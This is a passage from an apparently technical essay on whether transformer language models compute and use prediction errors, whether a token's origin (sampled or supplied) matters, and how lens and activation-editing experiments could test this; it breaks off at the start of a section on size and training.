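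Zhu and colleagues also study what happens when the errors add up. Sampled errors point in different directions and partly cancel, so the squared length of their sum grows slowly, on average by $1 - p(y_t)$ for each sampled token $y_t$. In the example that comes to 0.46 per token, or 46 after 100 tokens with the same prediction each time. Tokens from the source that favours C push the sum in a consistent direction, and after 100 of them its squared length would be about 4,260. (A real model would probably adjust its predictions long before then.)

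In eight Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, Zhu and colleagues found that the squared length for sampled text was within 3 per cent of the formula's value. They also found that the accumulated error, averaged over 300 random vocabulary entries, stayed near zero. This second result is less informative, because the entries of every error add up to zero across the whole vocabulary, whatever the source of the token.

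### A coin that nobody tossed

A model's predictions also change as text accumulates, and here the source can make a lasting difference. Imagine a forecaster who watches a coin of unknown bias and starts by treating every bias as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, Bayes' rule gives the next toss a probability of heads of

$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

The first forecast is therefore 1/2. It rises to 2/3 after heads and falls to 1/3 after tails.

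Suppose the forecaster samples the first toss from her own forecast and updates on it as if it were real. She gets heads half the time, so her next forecast is 2/3 or 1/3 equally often, with an average of 1/2. The average stays at 1/2 however many tosses she invents. A sequence of forecasts whose expected next value always equals its current value is called a martingale. If she instead watches a real coin that lands on heads nine times in ten, her average forecast after one toss is 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.63. After ten tosses it is 0.83, and after a hundred it is 0.89.

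An outside source doesn't always shift the average forecast, though, since a real fair coin would also leave it at 1/2. Invented tosses don't move the forecast on average, but they do move it in each run. If the forecaster keeps inventing tosses, her forecast settles somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. In about one run in five, invented tosses alone lead her to give heads a probability above 0.9 or below 0.1.

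The average surprise of the invented tosses also falls, from 0.69 nats towards 0.50, as the forecaster becomes more confident, while their average excess surprise stays at zero. Some theories, such as Joffily and Coricelli's, tie good feeling to falling prediction error. Under these theories, self-generated text can bring an improvement on average if error means surprise, but at temperature 1 it cannot if error means excess surprise.

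### Tests on language models

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether language models behave like the coin forecaster. They considered data whose order doesn't matter, such as coin tosses or the results of patients in a drug trial. If a model has seen the first $n$ items, $z_{1:n}$, the martingale property requires that

$$p(Z_{n+1}=z \mid z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+k}=z \mid z_{1:n})$$

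for every $k$. In other words, the model should make the same forecast for the next item as for an item much later on. To get the later forecast, the experimenters let the model sample the items in between, and average the result over many such continuations.

Part of this holds for any model that samples from its own distribution. After toss 50, its implied forecast for toss 75 must equal the average of the forecasts it would make after generating tosses 51 to 74. The martingale property also requires that forecast to equal the one for toss 51. A model fails the test if its predictions drift with position without new data.

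Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral 7B, two versions of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. In the coin experiments, the models saw 50 tosses of coins with biases of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, then generated 25 or 100 more. The researchers compared the results with those of a Bayesian forecaster that started from a uniform prior. Over 25 tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of that forecaster, with GPT-4 the main exception. Models left the range more often over 100 tosses. They did worse with numbers drawn from a bell curve. After seeing 100 numbers, all the tested models except GPT-3.5 clearly drifted within the next 50. In a simulated medical task written in words, with symptoms and diagnoses for 80 patients, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 drifted.

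Falck and colleagues call this drift "introspective hallucinations", because a model changes its predictions on average merely by querying itself. Their example is a drug company that has results for 50 patients and uses a language model to generate results for the other 50. If the property fails, the generated results can shift the drug's estimated benefit in a consistent direction.

Some of the drift over long continuations may come from occasional lapses. Falck and colleagues note that even a small chance of departing from Bayesian prediction at each step adds up to a large one over a long sequence. With a 1 per cent chance per step, the chance of at least one lapse is 22 per cent over 25 steps and 63 per cent over 100. They therefore focused on short continuations and removed outliers, which makes the remaining violations more convincing. But the data were simple and artificial, and the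 models are now several years old.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exact Bayesian forecasters and measure how much this worsens their predictions. They gave Qwen2.5 models sequences of 256 symbols and compared the models' predictions for the next symbol with the ideal Bayesian prediction. With two possible symbols, the 7-billion-parameter model was worse than the ideal by 0.020 bits per prediction and the 14-billion-parameter model by 0.011 (a fair coin toss carries one bit). With four symbols, the gaps were 0.039 and 0.022 bits. These figures include a small correction that keeps every symbol's probability away from zero. The models' predictions were also closer to the Bayesian ones than to the plain frequencies of the symbols so far, especially after few examples.

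This answers only part of the criticism. Chlon and colleagues scored predictions of the next symbol after supplied data, whereas Falck and colleagues found the most trouble after long stretches of the models' own samples. Small losses can also add up. If a model lost 0.020 bits at every step, it would lose 2 bits over 100 steps and, on average, give the whole sequence about a quarter of the probability the ideal forecaster gave it.

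The violations weaken the idea that a model reading its own output simply encounters its own predictions again. That output can shift its later predictions in a consistent direction, which would not happen to an ideal forecaster. However, the violations don't count against the equivalence argument, because the model's forecasts would drift in the same way if someone saved the invented tosses and supplied them to the same model in a new run.

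### One token and many tokens

A token's origin therefore changes the statistics of mismatch over many tokens, but not the operation the network performs on each one. Those statistics can affect what the model predicts next. When Asvin G. and Lindsey let the base version of Llama-3.1-70B continue web text, its entropy stayed roughly flat at temperature 1 and fell as the text went on at lower temperatures. The model generated all of these continuations itself, so the difference came from the sampling temperature alone.

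The network could also use the statistics to infer where a text came from, if it kept track of them. Suppose the text comes either from the model that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, or from the outside source that favours C, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. A single C is five times as likely from the outside source as from the model, but this is weak evidence because the model also produces C one time in ten. After ten tokens from the outside source, the odds would typically be about 860 to 1 in its favour. If the outside source had the same probabilities as the model, the odds would stay even, however long the text.

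## The view that no error comparison occurs in either case

If a network handles a sampled "Lyon" exactly as it handles a supplied one, it may not be comparing either token with its previous prediction. A sceptic can accept that every token has a surprise value and still deny that the network computes it. A new token changes the next prediction, but the network could compute that prediction from the tokens without using its previous prediction.

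The coin forecaster, who gives heads a probability of $(h+1)/(n+2)$ after $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, needs only two counts. When a toss lands on heads she adds one to each count and works out the fraction again, without looking at her last forecast. However, a second rule produces exactly the same forecasts. If $p_n$ is the forecast after $n$ tosses, and $x$ is 1 when the next toss lands on heads and 0 when it lands on tails, then

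$$p_{n+1} = p_n + \frac{x - p_n}{n+3}$$

This rule corrects the old forecast by a fraction of the error. If the first toss is heads, the error is 1/2, and adding a third of it (1/6) raises the forecast from 1/2 to 2/3, the same value that counting gives. Someone who sees only the forecasts can't tell which rule she follows. The sceptic's redescription objection relies on this, since a formula with an error term can fit a system that computes no error. But the forecasts don't show that she is counting either, so they can't establish the sceptic's view.

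### Belief updating without an error term

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, studied sources of text that have hidden states. One simple source repeats a pattern of three digits: a 0, a 1, then a random digit. A reader who starts at an unknown point has to work out from the digits where in the pattern the source is. The ideal reader keeps a belief state $\eta$, a probability for each place in the pattern, and updates it when a digit $x$ arrives:

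$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

The matrix $T^{(x)}$ holds the probability of each move between hidden states that emits $x$. The denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries, so the new probabilities sum to one.

Suppose the reader begins with a probability of 1/3 on each place in the pattern and sees a 1. Either the source emitted its fixed 1, with weight 1/3, or its random digit was a 1, with weight 1/6. Dividing by the total of 1/2 gives a probability of 2/3 that the random digit comes next and 1/3 that the pattern restarts with a 0. If the second digit is also a 1, it must be the random one, so the reader is certain that a 0 follows. Although that second 1 had a probability of 1/3, and so a surprise of 1.10 nats, the reader only dropped the histories that could not have produced each digit and rescaled the rest, without subtracting an expected digit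 from the actual one.

The sceptic has to concede that a system that divided at every step would come close to computing the surprise, because the denominator is the probability that the old belief gave to the new digit. But Shai and colleagues also give a formula for a whole sequence, which multiplies the starting belief by the matrices for all the digits and divides only once, at the end. For the digits 1, 1 the divisor is 1/6, the probability of the pair, and the calculation never produces the surprise of the second digit alone. A transformer can attend to all the earlier tokens at once, so dividing once seems at least as natural for it as dividing at every step.

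Shai and colleagues then looked for belief states in trained transformers. They trained one with a 64-dimensional residual stream on a source with three hidden states and three tokens. The ideal belief states for this source form a fractal when plotted in a triangle, and a linear map from the final residual stream reproduced the fractal. The map worked about as well on inputs not used to fit it, and failed when the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which input. A second source had 36 belief states, and the network represented them differently even though many lead to the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the ideal beliefs (an $R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but poorly matched distances between next-token predictions (0.31).

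The study did not look for an error signal, and a network could reach the same belief states by using one. The sources were also far simpler than language. Still, the result weakens the argument that a network must have registered a surprise because its predictions changed sensibly after a surprising token.

### Surprise calculated by outside code

An observer can calculate surprise for any text. Some serving software reports the log-probability of each token in a prompt, calculated from the network's final state at the previous position. For a supplied "Lyon" after "It is", it reports −4.61. Nothing returns this number to the network, and the reply is the same whether or not anyone requests the log-probability. The observer could also score the text with a second model, which would give each token a surprise value that the first network had no means of computing.

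Speculative decoding, a method for generating text faster, involves a comparison with consequences. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the larger model, whose text the user wants, processes them all in one parallel pass. Code outside both networks then decides which tokens to keep. If the larger model gave a proposed token $w$ the probability $p(w)$ and the draft model gave it $q(w)$, the code accepts it with probability

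$$\min\left(1, \frac{p(w)}{q(w)}\right)$$

Suppose the larger model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.90, "located" 0.06, "the" 0.03 and "Lyon" 0.01, while the draft model gives "Paris" 0.70 and each of the others 0.10. If the draft model proposes "Lyon", the code accepts it one time in ten. Otherwise, it draws a replacement from the tokens whose probability $p$ under the larger model exceeds their probability $q$ under the draft model, in proportion to $p - q$. Here the replacement is always "Paris". "Lyon" therefore appears with probability 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.01, the same as when sampling directly from the larger model.

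This procedure meets all four conditions for an error comparison, but the code, rather than the network, makes the comparison. The larger network processes the drafted "Lyon" because the same pass has to predict what would follow it. If the code rejects the token, it discards the keys and values for that position, and the network's next pass contains no trace of the rejection. The accepted tokens are also hard to classify as either supplied or sampled text, because another model proposed them but they follow the larger model's probabilities.

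### Networks with a built-in error

In a predictive coding network, each layer predicts the activity of the layer below, and the network is designed to compute the error in each prediction. It first adjusts its activations step by step to reduce the squared errors. During training, it then adjusts its weights as well.

Cacioli (2026), in *K-Way Energy Probes for Metacognition Reduce to Softmax*, trained networks of this kind to sort images into ten classes. During training, an extra term compares the output with the correct label. When the trained network is used, there is no label, so this term drops out and only the mismatches between layers remain. Over 13 steps of adjustment, these mismatches moved the activations by only about 0.0001 on average, because the first pass through the network had already brought the activations close to their resting values.

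Cacioli also tested whether the errors carry information that the output probabilities lack. Cacioli imposed each of the ten labels in turn, let the network settle, and added up the remaining errors. If the best label left much less error than the second best, the network should be more likely to be right. In every condition tested, this gap separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the output probabilities did. The evidence is thin (one random seed, 2.1 million parameters and 1,280 test images), and Cacioli lists several kinds of predictive coding network to which the explanation doesn't apply. But the result suggests that a network can have explicit errors and gain little from them in use.

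Ulmer (2019), in *Recoding latent sentence representations*, added an error to a language model. The model was a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and carries a hidden state forward. Ulmer wanted it to recover from sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which the reader discovers late that "man" is the verb. At each word the network computes an error signal $\delta_t$ and shifts its hidden state $h_t$ in the direction that reduces it:

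$$h_t' = h_t - \alpha \nabla_{h_t} \delta_t$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The correction operates in training and testing alike, and in testing the weights stay fixed.

Of the three signals that Ulmer tested, only surprisal needs the actual next word, because it depends on the probability that the network gave to that word. The corrected state can influence only later predictions, because a network that redid the same prediction would already have the answer. The other two signals measure the entropy of the network's prediction, averaged over several runs with random connections switched off or over several output layers. They push the network towards confidence, whether or not that confidence is justified. Ulmer calls all three "error signals", but the entropy signals have no target and so fail the second condition. The surprisal signal would meet it for both sampled and supplied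 words.

However, the surprisal signal is flawed because it gives very unlikely words small errors. For a next word with probability $p$, Ulmer's formula is $p^{-p} - 1$, which grows as $p$ falls from 1 to about 0.37 and then shrinks. "Paris" at 0.90 would have an error of 0.10, and "Lyon" at 0.01 an error of only 0.05. Reducing the error for a word as unlikely as "Lyon" makes the word even less probable, which is the opposite of what Ulmer intended.

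The corrections brought no significant gain. Ulmer measured perplexity, the exponential of the average surprise, for which lower is better. The ordinary network scored 126.6 and the best surprisal version 125.3, a difference well within the variation between runs. The entropy versions scored about 138 at best. This is weak evidence that training has little reason to produce an error signal in a large transformer, because it comes from a hand-made correction in a small recurrent network. A transformer has no built-in error term, but its layers could still learn to compute one if doing so lowered the training loss.

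### Error in training and error in use

A stronger form of scepticism holds that prediction error occurs only in training. *Predictive Processing*, a 2026 forum post, bases this view on a theory of consciousness. As the post describes the theory, a mind constantly predicts its input and uses the prediction error to update its neural weights, and this process gives rise to conscious experience. Current language models change their weights only in training, so the post concludes that if they are conscious at all, it is only then. It argues that adding an external database of memories would not be enough, because the model's internal picture of the world has to change. The post is openly speculative, and its writer had begun studying such theories only a week earlier, but many readers of the theory would probably draw the same conclusion.

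During training, the program computes the difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual token, and carries this error back from the output through every layer. This backward pass never runs in ordinary use.

Yet an error can change activations without changing weights. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* (Pain and Mann, 2024) describes someone who wakes at night and sees a sinister figure in the corner. When she turns on the light, the new input doesn't fit, and she sees a pile of clothes on a chair. On the predictive-processing account, an error has replaced one hypothesis with another within seconds. The error may also leave a lasting trace in her memory, but she can see the clothes without one. Cacioli's networks have one update for activations and another for weights, and Ulmer's network corrects its activations while its weights stay fixed.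 Frozen weights therefore don't rule out prediction errors in use. The forum post is about which errors give rise to consciousness, and it doesn't claim that frozen weights prevent errors.

If only errors that change weights matter, a token's origin makes no difference in ordinary use, when the weights are fixed. It does make a difference in training, where reinforcement learning can push a model away from a token it sampled itself. A model that kept learning while it talked to users, as some developers have attempted, could also have errors that change its weights during use.

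### When a signal represents an error

If a researcher finds activity in a network that rises and falls with surprise, a critic could still call it something other than prediction error, such as a response to unusual input. The same dispute arises over the brain, where theorists may call the same activity either "prediction error" or "sensory signal, adjusted for context". Deciding between the labels requires some account of representation.

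Shea (2012), in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, defends the error label for one class of brain signals. A metarepresentation is a representation of another representation, and people often regard the ability to form one as a sophisticated achievement. Shea finds it in a simple learning mechanism, which Pain and Mann summarise. The system stores an estimate $V$ of how much an action will pay. When the action pays $r$, the system computes the error and uses a fraction $\alpha$ of it to correct the estimate:

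$$\delta = r - V, \qquad V \leftarrow V + \alpha\delta$$

If the estimated payoff is 0.6 and the actual payoff is 1, then $\delta$ is 0.4, and with $\alpha$ at 0.1 the estimate rises to 0.64. $\delta$ is also 0.4 when the estimate is 0.1 and the payoff is 0.5. The signal therefore depends on the difference between the payoff and the estimate, and indicates how far the estimate was off. Because the estimate is a representation, the signal is a metarepresentation.

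Pain and Mann support this reading with teleosemantics, a theory on which a signal's content depends on what the signal is for. One part of a system sends a signal and another acts on it. If selection or learning has shaped both parts to work together, the signal's content is the relation to the world that explains why the receiver does better with the signal than without it. Here the estimate improves because $\delta$ matches the size of the estimate's inaccuracy. They extend the argument to predictive processing, where the error concerns a prediction passed down from a higher level, but leave open whether the brain works this way.

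Pain and Mann also consider the objection that a representation of a representation should come after the one it represents, yet in these systems the first-order representation seems to depend on the error signal that corrects it. They note that Shea's account has the same consequence, and reply that an error signal can keep a representation accurate without giving it its content. In their view, a model of the world gets its content from resembling the world in structure, perhaps loosely at first, and the errors then refine it. The reply seems sound, and the objection hardly applies to transformers. An outside program trains a transformer's predictions, so they don't get their content from any error signal that the network may compute in use.

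This account also answers part of the redescription objection. Two machines could make identical forecasts of the coin, one using two counters and the other using a register that holds the error. But if the first toss is heads and an engineer doubles the value in the register from 1/2 to 1, the second machine's forecast becomes 5/6 instead of 2/3. The counting machine has no such register to alter. A critic may still prefer another name for what the register holds, but the second machine does store that value and use it to make its forecasts.

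The account doesn't require a biological brain either. Pain and Mann accept that learning or deliberate design can give a signal its function, so pretraining could do the same if it favoured weights that compute an error and use it. That leaves the sceptic with the empirical claim that trained transformers contain nothing like the error register.

### What would refute the sceptic

A successful probe for surprise would not be enough, because rare words are surprising on average and the probe could score well by detecting them. A better test keeps the token fixed and varies how strongly the network predicted it. For example, "Lyon" is unlikely as the capital of France but close to certain as the name of the city where the Rhône meets the Saône. A signal that represents the mismatch should be strong in the first case and weak in the second. It should also distinguish a surprising token from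 an uncertain context, the distinction that excess surprise is meant to capture.

The experimenter would then have to change the signal without changing the tokens. If the network uses the signal as an error, strengthening it at "Paris" should make later processing more like what follows an unexpected answer, and weakening it at "Lyon" should do the reverse. Random changes of the same size should not have these effects. Asvin G. and Lindsey's finding that Llama represents surprise bears on whether the signal exists, but the sceptic can still deny that an error comparison occurs until the intervention succeeds too.

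The experiment could use supplied text alone, because the same tokens produce the same activations, apart from rounding, whether the model generated them or not. A negative result would be harder to interpret. A network could spread an error signal over several layers, as the transformer trained on 36 belief states did with its representation of those states, and a search of one layer at a time might miss it.

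## What a later position can read of an earlier prediction

The network can compare "Lyon" with its prediction only if both are available at the same position. It computes the prediction at the ninth position, which holds "is", but "Lyon" is at the tenth. Attention lets the tenth position read some of what the ninth has computed, but never the finished prediction.

### Attention reads from one layer below

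Each layer makes its keys and values from the residual stream as it stands when the layer begins. If $h_j^{(\ell-1)}$ is the stream at position $j$ after layer $\ell-1$, the attention part of layer $\ell$ at position $i+1$ computes

$$y_{i+1}^{(\ell)} = \sum_{j \le i+1} a_{i+1,j}^{(\ell)}\, W_V^{(\ell)} h_j^{(\ell-1)}$$

where $W_V^{(\ell)}$ is the matrix that makes the values. The formula leaves out a rescaling step, which Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, include in their version. Layer 3 at the tenth position therefore reads what the ninth position held after layer 2. It can't read anything that the ninth position adds in layer 3 or above.

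No attention head reads what the last layer adds at an earlier position, because no layer follows the last one. This limit is the same however far apart the two positions are. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Latent Feedback*, point out that it holds even in decoding, when the earlier position's deeper results have already been computed. Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, had already described it as a weakness of the design.

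The only other way the finished distribution can affect the next position is through the token that the sampling code draws from it. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, calculate that this token can carry at most about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Almost all of the distribution is lost, since the embedding of "Lyon" is the same whether the network gave it a probability of 0.01 or 0.99. When a developer supplies "Lyon" instead, the token carries no information about the prediction.

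The limit can stop a network from using its own results. Tirosh and colleagues cite an experiment by Biran and colleagues (2024) on two-step questions, such as "Who was the mother of the author of *Emma*?" Sometimes the network computed the answer to the first step in too late a layer for the remaining layers to complete the second. Copying that answer back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66 per cent of these failures.

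### Models that pass the prediction back

Some developers have removed the limit. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang et al., 2026) feeds the top-layer state from each step into the next, combined with the embedding of the sampled token. LIFT, a model by Tirosh and colleagues, passes back the output distribution, cut down to the 1,024 most likely tokens. The billion-parameter version had a perplexity of 18.81 with this channel and 19.62 with it switched off, so the channel lowered the loss by about 0.04 nats per token.

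LIFT has the earlier prediction and the actual token together before its first layer, so it meets the first two conditions for an error comparison. The gain doesn't show that LIFT represents a mismatch between the two, because the predicted distribution could help in other ways, such as by keeping alternative continuations available.

A token's origin could matter in such a model. The software can process LIFT's prompt in a single parallel pass, using a fixed learned vector in place of the predictions, and feed predictions back into the model only during generation. A sampled "Lyon" would then come with the distribution it was sampled from, unlike a "Lyon" in the prompt. The argument that the same tokens always produce the same activations applies to LIFT only if the software also processes the prompt one token at a time.

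The last layer's output may not be the most useful thing to pass to the next position. Xiong and colleagues tried passing the output of different layers, one at a time. The seventh layer worked best in an 8-layer model, and the eighth worked best in a 10-layer model. The advantage over the last layer was only about 0.004 nats, from one run per layer. They suggest that the last layer's output is specialised for choosing the next token, which the next position receives anyway.

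### A comparison in a four-layer model

In an ordinary transformer, a comparison circuit would have to work with a partly formed prediction. The ninth position's stream would hold that prediction, and the tenth position's stream would hold the actual token's embedding from the start. An attention head would have to copy the prediction to the tenth position, and some component would have to detect the mismatch.

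Suppose a model has four layers, and its prediction after "It is" develops as follows (the figures are invented):

| Layer at the tenth position | What it can read from the ninth | "Paris" | "Lyon" | Surprise of "Lyon" (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The embedding of "is" | – | – | – |
| 2 | The state after layer 1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| 3 | The state after layer 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| 4 | The state after layer 3 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
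| None | The state after layer 4 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

If the comparison happens in layer 3, an attention head reads a prediction that favours "Paris" only two to one. The feed-forward part of layer 3 can then write a mismatch of 1.61 nats into the residual stream. Layer 4 can use this mismatch at the tenth position and at every later one.

If the comparison happens in layer 4, the prediction is better and the mismatch is 3.00 nats, but no layers remain in which a later position could read it. The mismatch can still change what the tenth position predicts next. A comparison in a higher layer therefore uses a more accurate prediction but leaves fewer layers that can use the result. Neither layer's comparison would give the 4.61 nats that an outside observer calculates.

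The attention head could do part of the comparison itself. If its key summarises the ninth position's prediction and its query carries the identity of "Lyon", the match between them is strong when the network expected "Lyon" and weak when it didn't. But this match corresponds only to the score $z_w$ of the token that arrived, and surprise also depends on the scores of all the others:

$$-\ln p(w) = -z_w + \ln \sum_v e^{z_v}$$

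A network that computes surprise, even roughly, needs some estimate of the second term too.

### How early a prediction becomes readable

Researchers use two tools to see how far a prediction has formed by a given layer. The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's final readout to an earlier state. The tuned lens, from Belrose and colleagues (2023), first adjusts that state with a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$, trained separately for each layer to reproduce the model's final prediction. Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, give the two formulas:

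$$p_{\text{logit}}^{(\ell)} = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U\, \mathrm{LN}(h^{(\ell)})\big)$$

$$p_{\text{tuned}}^{(\ell)} = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U\, \mathrm{LN}(h^{(\ell)} + A_\ell h^{(\ell)} + b_\ell)\big)$$

$W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and LN is the rescaling step before it.

The adjustment matters most in the early layers. According to *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), these layers already contain information about the next token, but in directions that the unembedding doesn't pick up. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that the logit lens's top-ranked tokens in early layers were mostly outside the thousand most common, probably because the lens can't decode those layers' states. The same study's checks supported the tuned lens's early-layer results.

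*Darkness Visible* (2026) applied both lenses to 204,800 tokens in a 12-layer model and counted how often each layer's top prediction was correct. The last column of the table below follows from the layer constraint.

| Prediction after layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens | First layer that can read it at a later position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.9% | 10.7% | 4 |
| 6 | 8.6% | 16.2% | 7 |
| 9 | 22.7% | 29.7% | 10 |
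| 11 | 34.4% | 37.3% | 12 |
| 12 | 39.0% | 39.0% | None |

The next position's last layer can therefore read a prediction nearly as good as the finished one. A comparison halfway up the network would leave several layers to use the result, but it would have to rely on a much worse prediction. The averages also hide large differences between words. "Lincoln" was the top choice after "Abraham" from the first layer, but "second", in a phrase about the speed of light, became the top choice only in the last layer, whose output no later position could read.

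Riccio and Maturo used the tuned lens on ten GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They measured the average depth at which a word's surprise changed, on a scale from 0 at the input to 1 at the output. The median ranged from 0.38 to 0.50 across models. However, for 60 to 89 per cent of words, surprise did not complete 90 per cent of its total change until the top fifth of the network.

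These models are small and old, so the figures may not carry over to larger ones. But they make it harder to explain the surprise signal that Asvin G. and Lindsey found at layer 21 of Llama's 80 layers. If that signal comes from a stored prediction, it must come from the prediction as it stood about a quarter of the way through the layers.

### Readable predictions and used ones

The lenses show that a prediction is available to a later position, but this doesn't establish that the position uses it. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that the logit lens shows what information a state contains, and that the network may rely on information that never appears among the lens's top-ranked tokens. For the same reason, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, calls the lens correlational. Results from the tuned lens need even more caution, because it is trained to extract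 anything that helps reproduce the final prediction.

Contributors to an online forum raised this problem while discussing whether transformers do something like predictive coding. One suggested that a transformer reading several worked examples might predict each next token, compare it with the real one, and pass the error forward through attention to improve its later predictions. Another sketched a design in which every layer reads the predictions and the true tokens from the residual streams and corrects the errors between them. This design would satisfy the layer constraint, since each layer needs only the predictions formed so far, but the contributor stressed that nobody had shown that GPT models work this way.

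Someone then offered the lenses as evidence, and a contributor replied with the counterexample of an image classifier that detects lines first, then curves, then eyes and faces. A probe trained to guess the picture's class would improve at each layer, even though the early layers were only finding lines. The contributor wanted to see the same lens work at every layer, which would suggest that the network keeps its prediction in one consistent form and updates it. In the tuned lens results they discussed, using one layer's lens on another layer reduced accuracy slightly, and usually by more when the layers were further apart.

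The logit lens uses the same readout at every layer. When Brothers and colleagues applied it to English idioms, the median surprisal of the actual last word fell at almost every layer of GPT-2 XL, even where the model's own completion was wrong. This is some evidence that GPT-2 XL refines a prediction step by step at each position, but it doesn't show whether the next position ever reads that prediction.

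### A stored prediction or a fresh judgement

A network could also detect that "Lyon" is odd in "The capital of France is Lyon" without looking up an earlier prediction. Attention at the tenth position could collect "capital" and "France", and the feed-forward layers could compute that "Lyon" doesn't fit, much as a proofreader can mark the mistake without having guessed the last word in advance.

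This explanation avoids the problem of half-formed predictions. Once the token has arrived, the network only has to assess one city, which may take fewer layers than ranking the whole vocabulary. But the ninth position has already done much of the relevant computation, and training might well favour a head that reuses it.

The choice between the explanations decides whether the signal counts as a prediction error. In a fresh judgement, no trace of the earlier expectation takes part, so the first condition for an error comparison fails. The signal would measure how well a token fits its context, even if later layers used it. (In a mixed case, the tenth position could rebuild the old prediction from the words up to "is" and then compare "Lyon" with that. It would be a real comparison, but would take up room that the network needs for predicting the next token.)

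Both explanations predict a signal that rises with surprise. Both also predict the same result when "Lyon" appears as the city where the Rhône meets the Saône, because that context makes the word both more expected and a better fit. Directly strengthening or weakening the signal doesn't distinguish them either, because the change comes after the network has formed the signal.

### Changing the prediction and keeping the tokens

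To test whether the surprise signal comes from the stored prediction or from a fresh judgement, an experimenter could change only the keys and values at the ninth position, "is", so that "Lyon" became the expected answer and "Paris" an unlikely one. The experimenter would then rerun the tenth position with its token unchanged. If the signal comes from the stored prediction, the edit should lower it when the token is "Lyon" and raise it when the token is "Paris". If the signal comes from a fresh judgement, it should hardly change in either case, because the words are the same.

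The edit should exchange only the components that favour one city over the other. Copying the whole state from a question about the Rhône and the Saône would also bring in information about rivers, which could affect a fresh judgement. The effect should be compared with that of random edits of the same size. Testing both cities also helps, since simply damaging the stored state would probably push the signal in the same direction for both. In Llama, the edit would have to change keys and values at or below layer 21, since the signal at that layer can't depend on higher layers.

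If the judgement changed as expected, that would be good evidence for a stored prediction. If it didn't change, the network might have computed the judgement anew, but it might also have rebuilt the prediction, or the edit might have missed the directions that its attention heads read.

No published experiment appears to have done exactly this, although researchers have used similar methods. *Future Lens* (2023) moved a single hidden state into an unrelated text to see whether the model would continue with words from the original text. That experiment tests what a state predicts, but not whether a later position checks its token against the prediction.

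In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) asked Qwen3-4B to pick an integer from 1 to 30, and it answered 17. When they increased the activation of one unit in layer 29 at the last position before the answer, the answer became 15. Both numbers begin with the token "1", and the edit had ended before the network processed that token, so only the altered keys and values at the earlier position, in layers 30 to 35, could carry the change forward. Restoring the original keys and values brought back the original prediction for the second digit exactly.

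They also traced part of the path. Replacing the output of a single attention head in layer 33 brought back 17, although it reversed only 36 per cent of the edit's effect on the choice between 7 and 5. The other 31 heads in that layer together made almost the same immediate contribution, but their final effect was less than a quarter as large, mostly because the later feed-forward layers responded differently. An experiment on surprise should therefore measure both the signal in the layer where it forms and its effect on the output.

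The change from 17 to 15 was the only change in the favoured number across 199 measured conditions, and Huang and Liu chose the prompt for that reason. The two numbers were also nearly tied before the edit. On a new prompt, the same kind of edit still shifted the odds for the second digit, but the answer stayed at 17. The experiment measured which digit the model preferred after "1", not how surprising "1" itself was. The altered state may have held a plan for the whole number.

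With a small change, the same set-up could test for surprise. In all eighteen prompts that Huang and Liu examined, the edit made answers starting with "2" less likely relative to answers starting with "1", with a median change of 0.65 nats in the log-odds. An experimenter could supply "2" with and without the edit and check whether a surprise signal at "2" was stronger with the edit. The signal would have to appear in layer 30 or above, because the edit leaves all the lower keys and values unchanged.

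## Whether surprise is represented and used for both kinds of text

The most direct evidence that a transformer represents surprise and uses it comes from Asvin G. and Lindsey. In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, they found directions in the residual stream that track how surprising the latest token was. Pushing the model's activations along these directions made its next prediction more or less certain. This effect seems to work for any token, regardless of who wrote it. However, they also found that large chat models are more certain after their own text than after other models' text.

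### Entropy on own and foreign text

Chat models usually assign high probability to one next token when they write as the assistant. Llama's predictions had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own replies and 1.74 nats on ordinary web text. But replies and web pages also differ in subject, style and format, so authorship may not explain the whole gap.

The test with twenty prompts, such as "How do vaccines work?", is a fairer comparison. Asvin G. and Lindsey gave Llama its own answers and those of four other chat models in three formats: in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn and without chat markers. Llama's average entropy was lowest on its own answers in every format, and the gap was widest in the assistant's turn.

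To check whether Llama simply writes more predictable prose than the others, the researchers ran each of the five models on all five sets of answers. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If Llama's prose were the easiest to predict, every model should have had its lowest entropy on Llama's answers.

The base version of Llama, which has had no post-training, showed no such gap on the same answers. However, the chat version had written the answers labelled as Llama's, so the base version wasn't processing its own writing. A separate test used OLMo-3, whose developers released versions from several stages of training. Its base version showed almost no gap even on text it had generated itself.

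### Size and training

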